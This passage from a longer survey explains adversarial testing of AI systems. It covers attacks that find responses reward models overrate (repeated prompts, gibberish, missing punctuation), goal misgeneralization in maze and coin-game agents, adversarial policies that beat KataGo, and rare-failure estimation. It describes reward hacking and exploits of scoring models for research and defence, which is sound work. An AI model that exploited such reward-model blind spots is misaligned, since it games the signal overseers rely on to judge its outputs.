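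Redwood's automatic attacker had used the same idea, but often turned up harmless snippets that one classifier had wrongly rejected. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, avoided this by specifying which model should be wrong. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. The researchers first put both reward models on a common scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The adversary's reward is then

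r₁ − λ × r₂ if r₁ is above a threshold, and r₁ minus a large constant otherwise

Here r₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and r₂ is the score from the other. The threshold for each prompt is the average r₁ of ordinary responses from the starting policy. Below the threshold, the adversary can increase its reward only by raising r₁. Above it, lowering r₂ increases the reward much more than raising r₁ further does, because of the weight λ, for which the researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12.

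Suppose the threshold is 0 and λ is 10. A decent response that both models score at 0.5 earns the adversary 0.5 − 5 = −4.5, while one that the target scores at 0.5 and the other model scores at −3 earns 0.5 + 30 = 30.5. Without the threshold, the adversary could also earn −3 + 30 = 27 for a response that both models score at −3, which reveals nothing about what the target overrates.

After training, a filter keeps only responses that beat the threshold and have a value of r₁ − λ × r₂ at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. In an experiment with a gold reward, the full method succeeded on 93% of training prompts by a strict criterion. The rate fell to 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights on the two models, and zero without the threshold.

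### What the adversary found

Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it produced two responses that the target reward model and the gold reward ranked in opposite orders. Two similar responses can meet this criterion by chance, so they added a strict version, which requires a response that the target scores above average and the gold reward scores at least 1.96 standard deviations below average (the bottom 2.5% of a normal distribution).

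Adv-RM met both criteria on all 128 test prompts. An older attack that swaps words for synonyms met the ordinary criterion on 19% of prompts and the strict one on none. Rewriting responses in another style, such as Shakespearean English, never worked. The synonym and style attacks make small changes to an existing response, which seldom make it much worse.

The researchers also compared the adversary with a policy trained against the reward model for three times as long as was best for its performance. This policy was also optimised for high scores, but it met the ordinary criterion on only 8% of prompts and the strict one on about 1%. It often still wrote good answers, with quirks such as too much formatting. Optimising only for high scores does not favour bad responses, so it finds flagrant errors less efficiently than an adversary that is rewarded more for finding them.

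The team then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. Four human annotators labelled 50 pairs of responses for each model, without knowing which method had produced which response.

| Reward model under attack | Synonym swaps | Over-trained policy | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 24% | 83% |
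| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 18% | 79% |

Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one gave them to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others, so a list of known failures for one reward model would help little in testing another.

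Adv-RM's measured success rate also depended on the overseer. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it was 83% with human overseers, 71% with the language model DeepSeek-R1 and 24% with Llama 405B. Some of the gap may come from the scoring rules, which counted a language model's preference only if it stayed the same when the two responses were swapped. But a language model may also overrate the same responses as the reward model, which would make successful attacks look like failures.

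### When disagreement indicates a bad response

Disagreement between reward models may not warn developers about bad responses during ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with two reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The correlation between the models' disagreement and the gold reward was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the starting policy. It was −0.70 on the adversary's responses, where stronger disagreement tended to accompany lower gold reward.

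The two figures are compatible. If each model's score is the true quality plus its own error, subtracting one score from the other cancels the quality and leaves only the difference between the errors. On ordinary responses, these errors are fairly small and can be positive or negative whether the response is good or bad, so their difference is unrelated to quality.

The target scores the adversary's selected responses about as highly as ordinary ones, so a large gap between the two models' scores nearly always means that the second model scored the response very low. The second model is usually right because it is independent enough of the target's particular mistake. Disagreement is therefore a good way to find flagrant errors but a poor way to rank normal answers, and penalizing it throughout training would mostly add noise.

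### Retraining on the adversary's responses

Bukharin and colleagues next used the successful attacks as training data. For each prompt, they paired an adversarial response, labelled as rejected, with an ordinary response that scored above average, labelled as preferred. They did not pay people to check the labels because the attack had a high success rate. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

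Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as those trained on the conventional one. Their peak performance was only slightly higher, at least in the experiment with a gold reward, where conventional training peaked after about 50 steps. The main benefit was therefore that developers had more time before they needed to stop training.

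The improvement barely showed in accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, where the conventional reward model scored 83.3% and the retrained one 84.0%.

The method tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 hours on a single A100 chip. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the trained policy worse, probably because the adversary's responses were too similar. Attacks stopped succeeding after two rounds, but a different adversary might still succeed. The adversary gets no reward for exposing an error that both reward models share, so more rounds would not reveal it.

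### Search with a single reward model

REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), needs no second reward model. It starts with a policy whose responses are known to be mostly good or mostly bad, and steers them towards the wrong score. To find good responses that the reward model underrates, it uses a policy trained on people's preferences. At each step it picks, from the policy's most probable next tokens, one that lowers the score while keeping the text fluent. To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, it uses a policy trained on the same preferences with the labels reversed, and picks tokens that raise the score. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check that the responses were still good or bad as intended.

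The researchers compared REFORM with randomly perturbing existing responses and with asking a large language model to rewrite responses according to listed attributes. Both alternatives found bad responses that the reward model overrated. REFORM was no better at finding these, and its coverage was somewhat lower. But both alternatives largely failed to find good responses that the reward model underrated, and REFORM was clearly better at finding those.

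This is a mixed result for adversarial search. Optimisation makes overrated responses more common, and for finding those, random changes made without reference to the reward model worked about as well. The starting response was already bad, so a random change only had to raise its score. The harm from underrated responses is harder to see, because training makes the policy produce fewer of them and people reading its output are unlikely to notice the mistake.

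For retraining, Pathmanathan and Huang selected the 5% of training pairs that were easiest for the reward model, generated failures from them, and added the corrected pairs to the data. This enlarged each of two safety datasets by about 10%. They then tested the retrained models on responses that another model had padded, filled with repetition, or altered by misspelling or capitalising the harmful words. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy than the originals under these changes, although they did slightly worse when harmful words were capitalised. They were also more robust than models trained on datasets expanded to eight times their original size by mixing in responses to other prompts.

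On unaltered responses, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs in each, those drops amount to three and nine pairs, too few to establish that the new models are less accurate. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that these models are robust in general, and they note that the method finds failures but does not show why they occur.

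### What an ensemble can guarantee

A second reward model can expose the errors of the first, so a developer might train against the average of several. Such an *ensemble* makes it harder for a response to win by exploiting one member's mistake. How much harder depends on whether the members make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026) work this out for best-of-n in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*.

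Suppose each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

v = σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

If the errors are independent, v is σ²/J, so adding judges always helps. If they are perfectly correlated, v stays at σ² however many judges are added. The ratio σ²/v is the number of independent judges the ensemble is equivalent to. In an audit of real reward models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies an average correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8.

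The guarantee concerns a search through n responses. If the average error has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the chance that one response's error exceeds t is at most exp(−t²/2v). The chance that any of the n exceeds it is at most n times as large, which stops being a useful limit when t falls to √(2v ln n). This is also the bound on the expected error of the chosen response:

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v × ln n)

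apart from any constant that the judges add to every response to the same prompt. The expected loss of true quality, compared with the best response among the n, is at most twice this.

With n = 16, the bound is 2.4σ for one judge, 1.9σ for four correlated judges equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and 1.2σ for four independent judges. The bound grows slowly with n, but the correlated judges also lower it only a little. Searching 64 responses with those four judges gives the same bound as searching 16 with one.

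Reward models share errors because developers train them on similar data, from similar base models, to predict similar preferences. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier findings that ensembles work better when their members differ before reward-model training begins, but that all members still share some errors. If the people whose preferences make up the datasets tended to prefer longer answers, every reward model may learn to overrate length, and the average of ten models' scores will overrate it too.

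Disagreement within the ensemble does not reveal errors that all the judges share. The average disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, so it falls as the shared part of the error grows. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish judges that are all wrong in the same way from judges that are all right. For example, if every judge overrates long answers by one point, their scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were one point better. Detecting shared errors therefore requires outside evidence of quality, such as a human reader's rating or the result of a program that checks the answer. A single stronger model is an imperfect substitute, because its own errors look like errors that all the judges share.

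They also tested five judges on school mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. A small model wrote 32 attempts at each of 120 problems, and at least one attempt was correct for 44 of them. Picking the attempt with the highest average score from the five judges gave a correct answer for 12. This was a modest but measurable improvement over using a single judge, and averaging reduced the overstatement of scores more clearly than it improved the choices. No more sophisticated way of combining the scores did detectably better than a plain average.

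The researchers also derived a certificate that does not assume a normal distribution. It was valid but uninformative, because they estimated the variance from only 80 pairs of responses, and a useful limit would have required about 100,000. The main guarantee covers only a fixed source of responses, or a search whose errors remain well behaved given everything the searcher has seen so far. A policy that learns from the ensemble's scores may well break that condition, since it moves towards whatever the ensemble has just overrated. In experiments by Bukharin and colleagues, training against the average of several reward models, with or without a penalty for disagreement, was less stable than training against a single reward model trained on adversarial examples.

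### Meaningless text

The most extreme failures found so far involve meaningless text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. They trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, using only the target's scores as feedback, and their set-up led it to produce text outside natural language. They counted a response as a success if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

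Before training, 9 of 800 responses (1.1%) succeeded, and the average score was −18. After training, all 800 succeeded, and the average score was 44, compared with 17 for GPT-5's answers. The successful responses were strings of repeated fragments that any reader would immediately dismiss. Against a second reward model, built on a different base model, the success rate was 93%.

Strings of randomly chosen tokens averaged −3 on the first reward model and never beat GPT-5's answers. A tester who had tried only random strings would have correctly concluded that the reward model gives low scores to random nonsense. The reward model overrates only a tiny fraction of meaningless strings, and the attacking model found such strings by using the scores to guide its search.

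These findings may not matter in practice, because a chatbot in training does not write such strings. Shang and colleagues prove a mathematical version of this objection. Suppose the learned and true rewards differ only on some set of responses. If the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to write anything in that set, then training on the learned reward and training on the true one give almost the same policy. The result holds even if training uses exact averages over all possible responses, so it doesn't depend on responses from that set never appearing in a sample.

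In the theorem, the set's permitted starting probability shrinks exponentially with training time. Suppose the error in reward is as large as possible and the policies must differ by at most 1% in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event). With response features of length one, the set may then start with a probability of about one in two million if training lasts for one unit of the theorem's time, but only about one in 50 billion if it lasts for two. The theorem covers a simplified policy with a single prompt. It guarantees that the policies stay this close within the permitted time but doesn't predict what happens afterward, so longer training may still be harmless.

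The attack by Zhang and colleagues does not meet these conditions. Their set-up made the attacking model produce nonsense from the start, so it did not have to move away from ordinary language, and they switched off the KL penalty. A normal training run has neither feature. The objection therefore seems right about these strings, as it was about the string Kwa and colleagues found, which a chatbot would almost never have written.

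This argument is less convincing for milder kinds of nonsense. The adversary in Adv-RM began as an ordinary chatbot and learned to write responses without punctuation or with gibberish in the middle of otherwise normal text. It had an extra incentive to write badly, but it shows that training can take a policy from normal text to such responses. An optimiser is likely to do this if the policy already writes something similar now and then, such as a sentence with a missing comma, if each step towards the nonsense raises the score, and if the KL penalty is weak or training goes on for long enough.

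Reward models also score text that their developers' policies did not write, for instance when they rank or filter responses from elsewhere. The people who submit this text can choose it freely, so they can exploit an overrated response even if a chatbot would rarely produce it.

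## Searching for situations in which a trained agent pursues the wrong goal

A tester attacks a reward model by writing text, but attacks an agent by changing its situation, for instance the layout of a maze, the position of an object or the moves of an opponent. The tester must then interpret any failure, because an agent that has the intended goal may still fail for lack of skill.

### Goals that the training levels cannot separate

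In the coin game, every training level had the coin at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "move right" led to the same actions. An agent with the wrong goal would therefore pass even a billion more such levels. The rule of three would then give a correct and very low upper limit on the failure rate, but the tester still wouldn't know which goal the agent had learned.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this ambiguity precisely. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the unintended goal, or *proxy goal*, is also best for the intended one. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls well short of the best possible result on the intended goal. In one of the paper's games, a mouse is in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. Moving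 the cheese doesn't always produce a distinguishing level. If the only route to the corner runs over the cheese, a mouse heading for the corner will collect it anyway.

Such accidents also make test scores hard to interpret, because they can look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the coin game, reports that an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end still collected it in 59% of test levels, but a program that only switched at random between three rightward moves collected it in about 55.5%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin.

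Langosco and colleagues used a similar check, calculating how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it. Their agent missed the coin less often than such an agent would, so "move right" describes its behaviour well but perhaps not completely. They also examined the system's two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that predicted future reward. The critic predicted the most reward when the agent was next to the end wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, so a tester who had inferred the goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

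Sometimes the intended goal is itself unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. That is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, and the training levels don't show whether they did. A search can find such a case, but the overseer has to decide which choice is right.

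### How many separating levels are enough

The simplest remedy is to include some training levels where the intended and learned goals require different behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test, and more randomisation helped further. Another team's paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

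Other games needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around one corner of a maze. The agent still used the location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

Random sampling also becomes useful again when there are separating levels, which might expose the wrong goal. Without them, no sample is large enough, but if they make up one level in 50, a sample of 150 will very probably include at least one.

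### Distinguishing a wrong goal from lost skill

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares the probability of an agent's path if it was heading for some goal with the probability if it was following an arbitrary fixed rule for what to do in each position. In a small grid world, they tested two policies that failed the task, only one of which had a wrong goal. That policy reliably went to where the goal had been in training, and its path was several million times more likely if it was seeking a goal than if it was following an arbitrary rule. The other policy had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere, and the test gave it only a 7% probability of being goal-directed.

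The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, so researchers usually guess the proxy goal and check whether the agent is good at achieving it. In the game Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although it could use only half the keys. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen. Trying to collect the pictures was a mistake even for an agent that wanted keys, but the general pattern fits a learned goal of collecting keys.

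### Searching over mazes

A tester who doesn't know what the proxy goal might be can use an algorithm to search for levels where the agent does badly. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues tried this on agents that navigated three-dimensional mazes in first-person view and matched human performance on average. By optimising the mazes' structure, they found some, including surprisingly simple ones, in which the agents failed to reach the goal.

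In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) describe adversarial search, which their group at DeepMind helped to develop. One method searches for situations that minimise the agent's expected reward. It needs only the agent's scores in different situations, not a gradient, so it works on mazes, where a wall is either present or absent and cannot be adjusted gradually. Random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high probability of failure, but the search did. Removing many of the walls from these mazes did not stop the agent from failing, so the mazes' complexity was not the cause.

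The failures carried over to other agents, even ones with quite different architectures. This suggests that the failures came more from something the agents shared, perhaps the kinds of maze they trained on, than from an accident in one network.

These results are weak evidence about the agents' objectives. An agent that wanders without finding the goal may just be bad at exploring an unfamiliar layout, and neither account identifies another goal that the agents were pursuing. Kohli and colleagues describe the agents' failures in the mazes as failures of generalisation, which could include both poor exploration and pursuit of the wrong goal. A search for low reward cannot distinguish the two, because an agent scores zero whether it gets lost or deliberately goes somewhere else.

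### Regret

Low reward has another drawback as a target. If the algorithm may place walls freely, it can seal off the goal, and then no agent could score anything. *Regret* avoids this by measuring the agent against what was possible:

regret on a level = best achievable average reward − the agent's average reward

Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1 and a mouse has learned always to run to the corner.

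| Maze | Best achievable reward | The mouse's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, within reach | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An adversary that searches for low reward would rate the maze with the walled-off cheese and the maze with the cheese elsewhere equally. Of these two, an adversary that searches for high regret chooses only the second, which exposes the wrong goal, and it can do this without a description of that goal. But it would also choose a maze that this mouse lacks the skill to solve and a better mouse could solve, so high regret alone doesn't distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill.

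Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this adversary for training. In ordinary training, the agent tries to maximise its average reward over random levels. Suppose a share α of those levels are distinguishing and rewards run from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly does as well as possible on all other levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average is at most α below the best. Real training stops short of the best average, within some ε. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at an agent with the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

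In *minimax regret* training, the adversary chooses the levels and the agent tries to minimise the highest regret the adversary can cause. Because the agent can see which level it is in, a single policy can be optimal on every level, with zero regret. If training comes within ε of this, the agent's regret is at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it might meet in use. The adversary can choose to show the agent only separating levels, so it no longer matters how rare they were at the start.

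The guarantee holds only if the adversary can reach the distinguishing levels and the reward is correct there. Regret search might therefore have fixed the coin agent, but not ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which came from the reward itself. The guarantee also weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of the maximum regret.

### How the trained agents compared

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small maze games: one with cheese in a corner, one with cheese and a dish that are sometimes in different places, and a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and then tested each agent on levels of that kind.

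Agents trained on random levels pursued the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of those levels were distinguishing in the corner and chest games, or about 1% in the dish game. These agents were still skilled. They did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing ones. The 10% is well above the 2% that made a large difference in the coin game, so the share an agent needs varies by task.

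The researchers compared these agents with others trained against two adversaries. The simpler adversary drew random levels, estimated the agent's regret on each, and kept those with the highest regret to use again. The more flexible one, ACCEL, also made random changes to the levels it had kept. In the main experiments, those changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so both adversaries could find the first distinguishing level only by random sampling. They could then show it to the agent far more often than random sampling would.

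The regret method usually worked even when distinguishing levels were rare. In the corner game, every version of it produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best version worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. When no levels were distinguishing, the adversary had nothing to amplify, but it still succeeded when the researchers allowed edits that could move the cheese away from the corner.

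The best version, however, had an unusual advantage, because an algorithm solved each maze exactly and computed the highest possible reward. On a realistic task, the adversary would have to estimate that reward. The researchers tried using the highest reward the agent had ever earned on the level, but an agent with the wrong goal may never earn the reward that would reveal its mistake. In the chest game, agents seldom did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimated regret on those levels was too low and the adversary neglected them. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than training on random levels.

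These experiments are the most direct evidence for using adversarial search to find wrong goals, because the researchers knew both the intended and learned goals and could check that the agents' skill was intact. However, the experiments used only small mazes with a reward that was correct everywhere.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

An adversary can also be another player. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, learned mainly by playing against itself, so its base distribution was mostly games against an equally strong opponent that chose moves in the same way. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponents could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but could not read its weights.

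The first successful attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer rules in use. Training the attacking program took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The program won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo chose its moves with little or no looking ahead. A simple rule about when to pass stopped the attack completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new opponent against the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The opponent got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 *visits*, or steps of looking ahead, per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which take KataGo over an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the opponent took about 14% as much compute as training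 KataGo.

The opponent was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and learned to carry out the attack unaided, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading programs. KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness.

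### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games (initially 0.08%) from positions in which the attack was under way. The original opponent soon stopped beating KataGo. After Wang and colleagues trained that opponent further, it won again with a slightly different ring of stones.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of the same defence and tried two others. For the first, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's games played against the latest attacker. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network might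 have learned a local rule for judging whether stones were safe that failed on large groups.

The table gives the results of new attacks on each version. One figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research by the non-profit FAR.AI.

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Ring | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| Practice positions, May 2023 | Ring | 47% at 4,096 visits, 17.5% at 100,000 |
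| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% at 512 visits |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds, last attacker | Ring | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Ring | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits |

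Every defence failed against a new attacker, although some were harder to beat. After nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier attackers nearly every time. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the defender's compute to beat it at 512 visits, which is still a superhuman setting, but had little success at 4,096. The last attacker in the series did better at high visit counts and used 26% as much compute as the defender.

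Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find them similar and about equally easy to stop, but a defence that KataGo learned against one did not transfer smoothly to the next. The transformer also failed, so convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may have little incentive to explore such positions.

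Defending against any fixed attack took little compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defence. The researchers therefore think that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might be enough, if someone can find a faster way to produce it.

### Blunders in pursuit of the right goal

Adversarial search can find serious failures in a very strong Go agent, but these failures are weak evidence that the agent learned the wrong goal. In games it lost to the adversary, KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before it lost a ring of its stones. It behaved like a player who was trying to win but had misjudged the position.

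When KataGo looked further ahead, the ring attack's success rate fell from 97% of games at 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. This supports the reading that KataGo was trying to win. Looking further ahead helps an agent do better at whatever it is pursuing, so if KataGo had been pursuing something else, there would be no reason to expect it to win more. A coin agent that looked further ahead would probably just reach the right-hand wall more reliably.

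The passing trick is a less clear case. KataGo got no credit for territory that still contained a few of its opponent's stones. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones as dead, and passing might have been reasonable by that standard, so one could describe KataGo as playing for a slightly different score. But the trick worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little, which again suggests a mistake.

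KataGo's network resembles a reward model because it estimates the chance of winning from each position, and the program looks for moves that lead to high estimates. The attackers found positions that the network greatly overrates, much as Adv-RM found responses that reward models overrate. The disagreement is in this internal score, but the whole program's play is still best described as trying to win.

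A wrong goal may be easier to correct than a blind spot of this kind. The coin agent could already move around its levels and only had to learn to pursue the coin, which it did after training on a few levels that separated the two goals. KataGo had to learn to recognise a shape it had consistently misread. But the comparison is not quite fair, because Langosco and colleagues tested their retrained agents on randomly placed coins, and KataGo's defences also looked good until someone trained a new opponent against them.

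## Estimating failure rates too low to sample

Redwood's contractors needed about 26 minutes to find a failure in the last injury classifier, but that figure doesn't show how often a reader would encounter one. *Importance sampling* can correct for a search's bias if the tester knows exactly how strongly the search favours each case. The same draws then provide both examples of failure and an estimate of how common failure is.

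### Weighting each failure

Let p(x) be the probability of case x under the base distribution and q(x) its probability under the search distribution. The tester draws n cases from q, has the overseer judge each one, and calculates

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum, over the failures found, of p(x)/q(x)

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the case's *weight*. If the search makes a failure a thousand times more likely than usual, that failure counts as a thousandth of a failure.

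This estimate is correct on average. A single draw lands on case x with probability q(x), and contributes p(x)/q(x) if x is a failure and nothing otherwise. Its expected contribution is therefore

sum over failures of q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = sum over failures of p(x)

which is the true failure rate. Statisticians call such an estimate *unbiased*. The q(x) terms cancel only if q(x) is above zero for every failure the base distribution can produce, because a failure that the search can never draw drops out of the sum.

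Suppose a tester modifies the chatbot that invents a clinical trial once in a million responses, so that half of its responses contain an invented trial. If every such response has become 500,000 times more likely, each gets a weight of 1/500,000, or 0.000002. A sample of 1,000 responses yields about 500 invented trials, so the estimated failure rate is 500/1,000 × 0.000002, or one in a million. The count of 500 typically varies by about 16, so the relative error is about 3%. With ordinary sampling, the relative error is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so reaching 3% takes about 1,000 invented trials, or a billion responses.

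The modified chatbot in this example is unusually good, because it favours all the bad responses equally. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the general case:

(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of draws that are failures, and D is the chi-squared divergence between the mix of failures under the base distribution and the mix the search produces. In the invented example, r is 0.5 and D is zero. If the failures in that example came in two kinds, equally common under the base distribution, and the search drew one kind 99 times as often as the other, D would be about 24 and the relative error would rise from 3% to 22%.

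### A cluster that the search misses

A worse problem arises when the search misses almost all failures of one kind. Suppose 40% of the invented trials concern heart drugs and 60% concern cancer drugs, but the tester knows only about the heart drugs. The tester takes half the draws from the ordinary chatbot, so that every response remains possible, and half from responses with invented trials of heart drugs.

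In 1,000 draws, the tester sees about 500 heart trials, each with a weight of 0.8 in a million, and estimates a rate of 0.4 in a million. The chance that at least one cancer trial appears is 0.03%. If one does, its weight of 2 adds 2/1,000 to the estimate, 2,000 times the true rate. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimate, so the method is still unbiased. But 9,997 testers in 10,000 would report a rate 60% too low, with an apparent error of 3%.

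Testers often calculate an *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted draws that their weighted sample is worth, and distrust an estimate when a few large weights dominate it. That check would not reveal the problem here, because all the failures have the same weight and the sample looks perfect. Yang and colleagues use the check while building their own search distributions, but point out that the observed weights cannot show whether the search covers failures nobody has seen.

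Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) produced this error on purpose in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They estimated how often a small model would write a very toxic story, using two methods that concentrate sampling on failures. Both estimates were within 8% of the rate measured by direct sampling. The researchers then reused the same samples with a lower threshold, so that milder stories also counted. The measured rate was 2.9 in 10,000, but the two methods gave 1.1 and 1.2 because they had concentrated on the most toxic stories and sampled too few of the milder ones.

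### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

A tester must know roughly where the failures are to build a good search distribution, which is difficult when failures are too rare to observe. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues found a way around this problem for agents in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018).

"Rigorous Agent Evaluation" (Uesato et al., 2018) gives the example of a company that decides one accident caused by its self-driving car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is then worth deploying only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. To be reasonably confident of that from test drives alone, the company would have to drive at least 100 million miles. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would require 300 million miles without an accident.

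The experiments used two simulated agents. One drove a car around randomly shaped tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose and failed if it fell over. In both cases the tester could choose the starting situation but not the chance events that followed.

They trained a network, the *failure predictor*, to estimate the probability f that the agent would fail from a given start. Running the predictor takes almost no computation compared with running the agent, so a tester can screen thousands of starts and run the agent only from those it is most likely to fail from. To find a single failure, the tester draws a batch of ordinary starts, runs the agent from the one with the highest estimated f, and repeats until the agent fails.

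Estimating the failure rate requires a weaker preference for starts that are likely to fail. Uesato and colleagues prove that, with a perfect predictor, the best search distribution weights each start by the square root of f, its probability of failure. A start with a 1% chance of failure gets a tenth as many draws as an equally common start where failure is certain, even though it would produce a hundredth as many failures under random sampling. It needs the extra draws because its outcome varies from run to run.

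The predictor needs failures to learn from, but the final humanoid agent failed only about once in 110,000 episodes, and its entire training had taken fewer than 300,000. The researchers therefore trained the predictor on failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which had already been recorded during training. Because weaker versions fail far more often, the predictor may overstate the final agent's chance of failing. This does no harm if the chance is overstated by the same factor for every start, because the search distribution depends only on the starts' relative chances of failure.

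The key assumption is that the weaker versions fail in related ways to the final one. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. This would happen if the agent learned a new and dangerous strategy late in training.

They tested five agents of each kind. The table gives medians for the search and, for estimation, the number of episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence.

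| Task | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a failure, random sampling | 1,000 episodes | 110,000 episodes |
| Finding a failure, failure predictor | 5 episodes | 33 episodes |
| Median saving | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Estimating the rate, random sampling | 11,000 episodes | 510,000 episodes |
| Estimating the rate, failure predictor | 750 episodes | 15,000 episodes |
| Saving | 14 times | 34 times |

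The improvement over random sampling is much smaller for estimation than for search, because a search can stop at the first failure of any kind, while an estimate has to include every kind that contributes much to the total. When the time spent training the predictor is counted, finding a failure was 27 times faster than with random sampling for the driving agent and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

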